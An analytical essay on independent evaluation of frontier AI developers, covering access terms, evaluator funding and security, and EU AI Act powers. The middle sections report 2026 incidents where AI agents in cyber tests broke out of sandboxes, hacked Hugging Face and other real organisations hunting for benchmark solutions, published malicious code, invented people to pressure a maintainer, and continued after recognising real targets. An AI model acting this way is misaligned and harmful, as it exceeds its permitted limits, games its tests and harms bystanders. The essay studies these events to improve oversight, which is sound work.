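But conversations are most useful where the records are poor, and in those cases the rule lets OpenAI control what Apollo can publish. The rule also puts the employee at risk, because if only three people knew about the monitor, a request for attestation would suggest that one of them had talked to Apollo. Apollo could wait and combine several requests, or ask a broader question ("was any monitor off during this run?"), but neither would protect someone whose information was very specific.

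OpenAI also controls whom Apollo talks to. It approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from NPR, the company says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that the attestation process exists for things they learn informally. An employee still can't quietly report a problem through Apollo.

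A simple improvement would be for Apollo to publish how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, by broad subject. Readers would have little reason to worry if OpenAI declined one of 20, but if it declined nine, including seven about monitoring, they would know to ask about monitoring. The agreement already lets Apollo disclose refusals, so publishing a count seems to be within its terms.

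### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's terms don't give assessors employee-like access. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

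Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms and adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the article's tone warrants caution, but the terms it quotes come from the announcements.

The narrow scope of OpenAI's four assignments is a bigger problem than any single restriction. None of them covers what thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's primary job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR could find every instance of misbehaviour in its training run without learning whether managers had overruled a safety team before a different model's release. The four assessments don't add up to a broad one, because no evaluator is assigned the questions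 that fall between them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, by contrast, expressly includes incidents and practices. It is closer to AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, a level that calls for records of decisions and interviews across the company.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are a fair defence of the programme, but neither shows that it is what Altman promised. OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord and, according to thezvi, left out Altman's pledge of 12 September.

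OpenAI's terms have improved. In June, its communications staff had to approve METR's text. In the summer pilot, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions. By November, Apollo and Transluce had the right to explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Nathan Calvin, who has criticized METR's assignment as too narrow, still called the four projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to better ones. Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 will be an early test of whether they do, because OpenAI has said it intends to give broader access by then.

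### Three dismissals in October

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. According to thezvi, the company's reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

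The former employees say that OpenAI is retreating from embedded evaluation. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access to safety information. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". All three argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden.

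People who have just lost their jobs have reason to think badly of their employer, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss in public. Even a company that welcomes evaluators needs rules about what its staff can share, since a well-meaning employee could expose customers' data or an unpatched flaw. The former employees' statements don't show whether OpenAI applied such rules fairly. On the terms of access, however, two of them describe negotiations or evaluations they saw firsthand, and the published terms fit their account.

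The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An OpenAI employee deciding in December whether to mention a worry to an Apollo researcher will know that three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with outsiders. If the employee isn't sure what the limits are, it is safer to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what its employees can tell an embedded evaluator without asking first. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is a rough version of such a rule.

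### How much six people can read

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), thinks the comparison reflects poorly on the company. Large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas METR has six people who must both read internal documents and design their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems where they have time to look, and to miss others. John Strand, another security specialist quoted in the article, called the access "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for."

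Banks also don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. Examiners have legal powers, so a bank can't end the arrangement if it finds their questions unwelcome.

Krell's point about numbers is easy to illustrate with Apollo's assignment, which also involves six people. Suppose OpenAI's staff have produced a million transcripts of AI agents at work, and that ten of them contain an attempt at sabotage. If each evaluator read 50 transcripts a day for 80 working days, the team would read 24,000, or 2.4% of the total. With a random selection, the chance of seeing even one of the ten would be

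1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

If the team found no attempts, it could use the rule of three to rule out only rates above about 1 in 8,000, so a million transcripts could still contain up to 125 attempts.
Reading 50 transcripts a day is also optimistic, because an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of pages.

Evaluators can get around this by having AI read the transcripts first. If an AI reader caught 80% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would pass on about 10,000 transcripts, eight of them real. Six people could check those in about 33 working days. But the result then depends on the AI reader, which may be unreliable. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, over three visits, and so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote that the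 agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. An AI reader may also share the blind spots of the model it is checking, particularly if the same company trained both.

The quickest way for an evaluator to find the ten relevant transcripts in a million is to ask a staff member who remembers one of them. Restrictions on talking to staff therefore hinder an evaluation more than they appear to. An evaluator who sees fewer documents but can talk freely with staff could easily learn more than one who sees every document but can talk only to approved contacts.

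### Who pays the evaluators

Neither METR nor Transluce takes money from the companies for these assessments. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If an embedded evaluator cost $1 million a year including overheads, the six at Anthropic would cost $6 million a year. METR could therefore probably afford a larger team there, if Anthropic agreed and METR could find the people.

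Donations remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but others can remain. A donor may own shares in an AI company or have strong views about what evaluators should find. As METR found with the Frontier Risk Report, an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has something to lose even if the company doesn't pay it.

Faculty's position is more awkward because its owner, Accenture, does business with Anthropic. Suppose Faculty earned $1 million for an evaluation while Accenture earned $50 million from work involving Anthropic's models. A harsh report could cost the group far more than the evaluation was worth, and Faculty's staff would know this without anyone telling them. Audit firms faced the same problem when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Faculty's testing may still be very good, and Anthropic could use it to find faults before release. But the public would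 have less reason to trust it, especially if Anthropic could also control what Faculty published.

Goodfire has a different kind of tie. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI's interest may still affect how Goodfire thinks about criticising it, so readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the talks. OpenAI's protocols have a section on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and a company with a stake in the result.

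Developers could pay into a pooled fund, perhaps in proportion to how much computing power they use for training, and a body they didn't control would choose and pay the evaluators. A firm would then not lose its next contract for publishing a harsh report, and a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient evaluator. The choice of evaluator matters at least as much as the money, so the fund would solve only part of the problem if Anthropic and OpenAI could still reject any evaluator it sent. They would need to accept whoever the fund appointed, with objections limited to specific grounds such as a security risk or an evaluator's job offer from a competitor.

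### METR's proposals and the developers' objections

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed conditions for embedded assessments. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish in good time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a separate proposal that month, METR called for a broad survey of misalignment at a developer, focused on the worst that its agents could plausibly do. Evaluators would analyse internal incidents and run their own experiments, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

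Both companies do best on openness about limits, since METR can report the restrictions on its work at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce can report theirs at OpenAI. The companies differ most clearly on private interviews. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, but this doesn't guarantee that a manager won't find out who said what. OpenAI's list of approved contacts and its attestation rule conflict directly with the proposal.

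Developers have serious reasons for wanting control. Evaluators who learn how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, and Reuters reported in October that this worries AI companies. An employee who leaves for a competitor poses the same risk, but the company has usually had more chance to vet and supervise employees. Non-disclosure agreements and cooling-off periods reduce this risk, but people still remember the training methods they learned. Evaluators are also targets for hackers, and each additional laptop with access to internal systems gives hackers another way in.

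Privacy and legal privilege are stronger reasons to withhold material. Customers didn't agree to let METR read their conversations, and a company that shared its lawyers' advice with an outsider might lose the right to keep it confidential in court. A company could abuse this privilege by routing embarrassing material through its lawyers, so evaluators should at least be able to report how often the company invoked it.

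A defined scope has advantages for the evaluator too. Apollo has four claims to test, and anyone can later check whether it tested them. Without a defined scope, six people might spend four months on whatever they noticed first. Narrow assignments also take less of the developer's staff time, which matters because the most useful people to interview are often those busiest with safety work. A scope that can't change is a problem, though. If Transluce discovers in its second week that a problem lies in the training data, it will have to ask for more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it.

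*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is plainly right for a flaw in a monitor, because an AI agent or a human attacker could exploit a published description. The summary of the summer pilot at OpenAI came out in October, ten weeks after the exercise ended, and OpenAI said it had by then patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the delay had achieved its purpose.

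The same reasoning doesn't apply to findings about a company's conduct. If an evaluator discovers that a company skipped a safety review it had promised, nobody can exploit that information, and the company can't undo the omission. A sensible agreement would delay publication of technical flaws for a fixed period, such as the 90 days that security researchers often allow, and give the company only a few days to correct factual errors in other findings.

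## When testing itself becomes a security risk

During evaluations of their hacking skills in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people. Developers who limit outside access usually worry about what an evaluator might steal or leak, but here the models under test did the damage. Several of these tests involved outside evaluators, though the most serious incident began inside OpenAI.

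### The incidents of summer 2026

Evaluators have good reason to test a model's hacking skills with some safeguards off. If a classifier blocks every attack, the model scores close to zero, and the test doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the classifier. The evaluator relies mainly on a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems, to protect everyone else. The model typically gets a simulated target and has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

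In July, OpenAI was testing several of its own models on ExploitGym, a very difficult benchmark of this kind. The models had reduced refusals, and OpenAI had left off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity (OpenAI, 2026). The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting it to other systems. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions.

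OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour partly to tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Security staff wiped the board in early July while repairing an outage, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know what the board was, and cyber tests resumed.

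OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a cyber evaluation firm. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

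The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, though it had already broken in.

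Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, because an open internet connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going.

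Other developers had used the same supplier. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test because the site had the same name as the fictional target. According to a news report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May, and Meta had disclosed a similar incident. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario.

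UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases it had been only narrowly avoided.

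Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This implies that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would go out of bounds again. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Faulty instructions had also led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

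| Test | Internet access | Safeguards off | Who noticed the incident | Made public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in-house | Blocked, but the models got around the block | Production classifiers; refusals also reduced | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Open by mistake | Classifiers and misuse monitoring; safety training stayed on | Anthropic, months after the earliest incident | 30 July |
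| Irregular, with OpenAI's models | Open by mistake | Some, to measure underlying ability | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| UK AISI | Open by design | Developers' cyber classifiers | UK AISI's security team, on 28 July | 4 August |

Disclosure worked unusually well in this case. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, found all three incidents the next day and told Irregular three days later. Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after that. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Without OpenAI's announcement, these organisations might never have found out.

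### Outside access or poor isolation?

A ban on outside cyber tests would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI, but not the attack on Hugging Face.

There is some evidence against outside testing. Anthropic acknowledged that its security work that spring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". When it reviewed recent tests in its own sandbox, it found that models had used various misconfigurations, but none had broken out to reach forbidden external resources or compromised anything outside the sandbox. When a developer works with an outside tester, each side can assume that the other has cut off internet access. A tester with many customers can also repeat the same mistake with all of them, as Irregular did.

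In-house tests have a different weakness because they run close to a developer's most valuable systems. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Anthropic's tests with Irregular ran on separate infrastructure with no connection to Anthropic's sensitive systems.

On balance, the evidence points mainly to poor isolation and late monitoring, which were problems in both in-house and outside tests. OpenAI had described its test environment as highly isolated, so a sandbox alone isn't enough. UK AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and noticed its incident only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterward. Live monitoring could have limited the damage in all of these cases.

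Hard or impossible tasks are another common factor. Both OpenAI's agents and some of UK AISI's went furthest when they found no legitimate way to succeed. Checking that every task has a solution takes little work compared with building a better sandbox, but it wouldn't prevent every case, since some of UK AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

### New conditions for outside testers

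Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. In-house tests resumed after a brief pause, and by 31 August outside tests had resumed too. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
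- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable.
- The prompt sets limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, ends any run that goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

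The fourth rule responds directly to what happened in July. An instruction still applies even if someone has made a mistake, but if a claim about the environment is false, as it was at Irregular, the model has to guess whether its instructions or its observations are wrong.

These are sensible rules, but they affect what outsiders can measure. A tester who needs internet access, as UK AISI thought it did, now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This gives the developer a say in how outsiders design their tests. Early stops can also lower a score. If a monitor ends 20 of 100 runs and the model solves 40 of the other 80, the score is 40% if the tester counts the stopped runs as failures and 50% if the tester excludes them. Testers should therefore publish the number of stopped runs.

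The monitoring rule also strengthens the case for access. Outside testers can't monitor a model's reasoning without seeing its raw chain of thought, and many evaluators have had to negotiate for that access. A developer that asks for this kind of monitoring has to let testers see the chain of thought.

OpenAI was less specific about outside tests. On 4 August it promised to review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring and reporting, but it set no new rules for testers. In its own research, however, OpenAI temporarily stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then began requiring stronger isolation. It said that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays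 to frontier research".

The evaluators changed their practices too. Irregular paused the affected tests and began writing a guide to containment. UK AISI is building finer controls on network traffic and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default in cyber tests. It is also checking old evaluations for similar behaviour.

SC Media's column also suggests a change to contracts. If an evaluator discovers three months later that it configured a test wrongly, the customer should be able to find out whether its own runs were affected. That requires the evaluator to record the configuration of every run.

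### Five risks and RUSI's matrix

Giving evaluators access creates several dangers, and a measure that reduces one may not reduce the others. A thief who copies a model's weights can use it without any safeguards. Leaked trade secrets, such as a training method, help competitors even if the model stays secure. An evaluator could misuse a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Criminals or foreign governments could attack the evaluator if its defences are weaker than the developer's. Finally, the model could harm bystanders such as Hugging Face, which, unlike a developer, had no chance to weigh its losses against the value of the test.

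Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) offer a way to sort most of these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, developers and security experts. Their Access–Risk Matrix, published in May 2026, rates how much each of eight kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, contributes to each of eight kinds of risk. The rating is "high" if the access is the main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it, "medium" if the access makes the attack easier, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly.

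Permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, has the highest risk ratings overall. The table shows these ratings and how each risk would change if the evaluator fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers.

| Risk | Rating | What could go wrong | With a separate copy on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone copies the weights with the safety training removed | Much less likely, since the evaluator never holds the weights |
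| Capability reconstruction | Not applicable | – | – |
| Model manipulation | High | Someone plants hidden behaviour | Only the test copy changes |
| Jailbreak | High | Training removes the refusals | This may be the purpose of the test |
| Weaponisation | High | Someone uses the altered model to cause harm | Still possible for anyone who can use the copy |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | Changes produce unexpected behaviour | Still possible, so the copy needs a sandbox |
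| Credential compromise | Medium | A thief gets the evaluator's login | Still possible |
| Access persistence | High | The login still works after the test | Automatic expiry prevents this |

This helps to explain an apparent disagreement. Charnock and colleagues think AL2, a level of access that includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Both can be right, because the matrix covers everything up to full control of the weights, whereas an evaluator at AL2 usually needs only to submit training data and query the result. The developer should then worry mostly about stolen logins and misuse, and can limit both with short access periods and hardware security keys.

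The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so an attack that nobody has tried can be rated "high". Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change. Google supported their project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, but they argue for calibrated protections rather than blanket restrictions.

The matrix also has no column for the summer's main problem, which was models causing harm on their own. Hurel and colleagues focused on human attackers and accidents, and mostly set this problem aside. The closest columns are weaponisation, in which a person uses the model to do harm, and accidental exposure of sensitive information. A developer that had followed every recommendation in the matrix could still have had its agents attack strangers. The obvious addition is a column for harm by the model itself, with ratings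 that depend on the tools and network access it has during a test.

### Attacks on METR

An evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased models is an attractive target. In February 2026 METR described how it protects these models. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its output, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as displaying the title of a calendar event on a meeting-room screen or confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to a model.

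Two incidents soon tested these protections. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in an app written with AI left the server open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing, which the developer had given METR for free (METR, 2026).

METR didn't notice sooner because its own work looked similar. Large evaluations use a lot of computing and produce many strange errors, and because the credits were free, there was no bill or spending limit to alert it. Free access keeps METR financially independent of the developers, but it also removed a common safeguard against theft.

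In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. Around the same time, it had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results, including some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the affected service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data.

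Separating sensitive work from the rest limited the damage in March. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, so the thief didn't gain access to them either. In May the separation failed because someone had put sensitive output in a database meant for ordinary results. METR was lucky that the person who found it was honest. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate infrastructure.

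METR held a SOC 2 Type I security certificate, for which an auditor checks only the design of an organisation's controls on a single date. Developers that want more assurance could ask for Type II, which also tests whether the controls work over a period of months. That would cost small evaluators more, and some good evaluators might have to drop out if developers made it a condition of access.

METR's candour is also useful. It disclosed the database error, the cost of the theft and why it had missed the theft, although all three could make developers more reluctant to trust it. Some of the companies saw the post before publication, and METR made minor changes to the wording in response to their feedback.

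### Testing a model without handing it over

Three technical approaches could reduce what evaluators and developers have to reveal to each other. The simplest is a remote interface, where the evaluator sends a program to the developer, who runs it on the model's internals and returns only the results. This hides the weights from the evaluator. If the interface returned at most one megabyte per analysis, copying a trillion-byte model would take a million analyses. However, someone could still learn a lot about the model from the results, or train an imitation on its answers.

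Remote interfaces can already work with the largest models, because the model runs on the developer's usual machines. They mainly require staff time to build the interface and check that each program is safe. Their weakness is that the developer sees the evaluator's test and controls the computer that runs it, so the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the right program on the right model.

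A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a sealed area of a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A test would work roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on the software that will run the test.
2. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the software it has loaded, and both sides check that the hash matches what they agreed.
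3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

Some recent AI chips support enclaves, but a leading model runs on many chips at once, so the developer has to protect every chip and the connections between them. Encryption slows the work down and makes failed runs harder to fix, because engineers can't look inside. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves against theft and accidental leaks, but they also say the machines that run models are at risk from side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Enclaves are a plausible way to protect frontier models during testing, but they are not yet a routine part of that testing.

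The third approach is a mathematical proof that the developer carried out a stated computation. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each question, the developer returns the model's answer and a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights, but the developer usually still sees the questions.

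With proofs, the evaluator doesn't need to trust a chip, but producing them takes far more computing than running the model. If an answer takes one second on one chip and its proof takes 10,000 times as long, proving 1,000 answers would take about 116 days of chip time. The evaluator could cut this to about six days by asking for proofs of only 50 answers, chosen at random after the developer has committed to all 1,000.

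Sampling catches large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating. If the developer had used a different model for 100 of the answers, 50 random checks would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time. If it had replaced five dangerous answers, the checks would miss all five about 77% of the time. Five answers may be enough to change a result from alarming to safe. For now, proofs are more practical for small models or short calculations than for a full evaluation of a frontier model.

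Neither enclaves nor proofs show that the public is using the model the evaluator tested. To show that, the developer would have to produce the same commitment for the version it sells, and do so again after every update. Enclaves and proofs also can't fix a bad set of test questions.

### When the evaluator has secrets too

Discussions of secure access mostly concern the developer's secrets, but evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as held-out questions and classified facts. Advocates of mutual privacy argue that a test should reveal only its agreed result, so that neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. Of the three approaches above, only enclaves come close to providing this.

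The summer's incidents showed that the model under test can also threaten evaluators' secrets. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in search of a benchmark's solutions. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, where future models might train on it. Withholding test questions from a developer is of limited use if the developer's model can obtain them.

Mutual privacy also creates a risk that was easy to overlook before July. If an enclave hides the test from the developer and the model's internals from the evaluator, both may fail to notice when an agent starts attacking someone else. Encryption protects secrets inside the enclave, but it doesn't stop an agent with an internet connection from doing harm outside it. The live monitor therefore also has to run inside the enclave and be able to stop the test, and both sides have to agree beforehand on what it may reveal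 when it does.

One workable arrangement would be to encrypt a log of every run so that the evaluator and the developer can open it only together. They would open the relevant part if the monitor stopped a run or an outside organisation reported an attack. The evaluator's questions would stay private in ordinary tests, and victims of an incident could still find out what had happened to them.

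## What EU and US law require

Outside evaluators have had to negotiate for nearly all the access described so far, and a developer could refuse if it disliked their questions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to an advanced model and to fine a developer that withholds it. The main AI safety laws in California and New York require developers to publish information, but not to let anyone test their models.

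### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the act, if the documents the provider has supplied aren't enough. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.

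The act mentions programming interfaces and source code but says little else about what access means. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
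- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

On paper, this access is at least as deep as AL3. OpenAI promised outside evaluators this kind of access in September and then didn't provide it. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so an inspector checking how often a chatbot refuses ordinary requests might not get the model's weights.

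The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters because a rate limit can turn hours of testing into years. It can require the provider not to log the Commission's tests, which UK AISI can only request. Turning off logging keeps the test questions secret, but in light of the incidents of summer 2026 it is also dangerous. If the provider can't watch a test of hacking skills, the Commission will need to monitor the test live itself.

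Article 92 gives the AI Office access to models, but it covers access to people in much less detail. Before requesting access to a model, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office has stronger powers over certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. For these systems, it can inspect premises and interview people. Its power to question an engineer may therefore depend on whether it is investigating a model or the chatbot built on it. This distinction is odd, since staff often know where the relevant records are.

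The Commission can test models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and most other evaluators with experience of unreleased models have such contracts. The Commission could still appoint them, because it only has to take these ties into account. In some cases it probably should, because a strict ban would leave it with experts who had never tested an unreleased model. Providers can give reasons for objecting to an expert, but they can't veto the appointment.

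### Fines and emergency bans

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can face a fine for refusing access to a model, for giving incomplete or misleading information, for ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or for breaking the act in some other way. The breach must be intentional or negligent. If T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the largest possible fine is

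max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with sales of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

A fine of 3% of annual turnover is only about 11 days of sales. For a company whose sales have tripled since the previous year, it is less than four days of current sales. A developer that expected an honest evaluation to delay an important release by a month could find it cheaper to refuse access and pay the fine.

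The Commission's control over the market is a stronger threat. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also block a model from the EU market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the AI Act. Neither the British nor the American testing institute has a comparable power.

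A final decision will take much longer. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, can see the evidence against it, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel a fine. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and some of its investigative steps restart that period, normally up to a total of ten years. These safeguards are fair when hundreds of millions of euros are at stake, but developers now replace their best models within months, so the Commission could easily be ruling on a model that nobody uses any more.

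### Who sees the results

Under the confidentiality duty in *Article 78* (Future of Life Institute), everyone who applies the AI Act must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code. *Recital 167* (European Commission) adds national security and classified information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Authorities receive documentation, companies that build on a model receive what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content. These three audiences resemble those in the Canadian institute's guidance.

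A 2025 article on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog warns that companies may abuse such rules by claiming basic functions of a system as trade secrets to avoid their transparency duties. The implementing regulation addresses this well, at least in proceedings that could end in a fine. The European Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and describe every redaction. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as public. It can also disclose a real secret if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the company a week to object.

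Under the EU's rules, someone other than the company decides disputes. METR has no such outside decision-maker to appeal to in its dealings with Anthropic and can only object in public.

But those rules mainly determine what the accused company can see of the case against it. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, or even to announce that it carried one out. The Commission could therefore have deeper access than any other evaluator and still be as secretive as the US centre. It could avoid that secrecy by keeping the same kind of public register that would suit the government institutes.

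### The code of practice on outside evaluators

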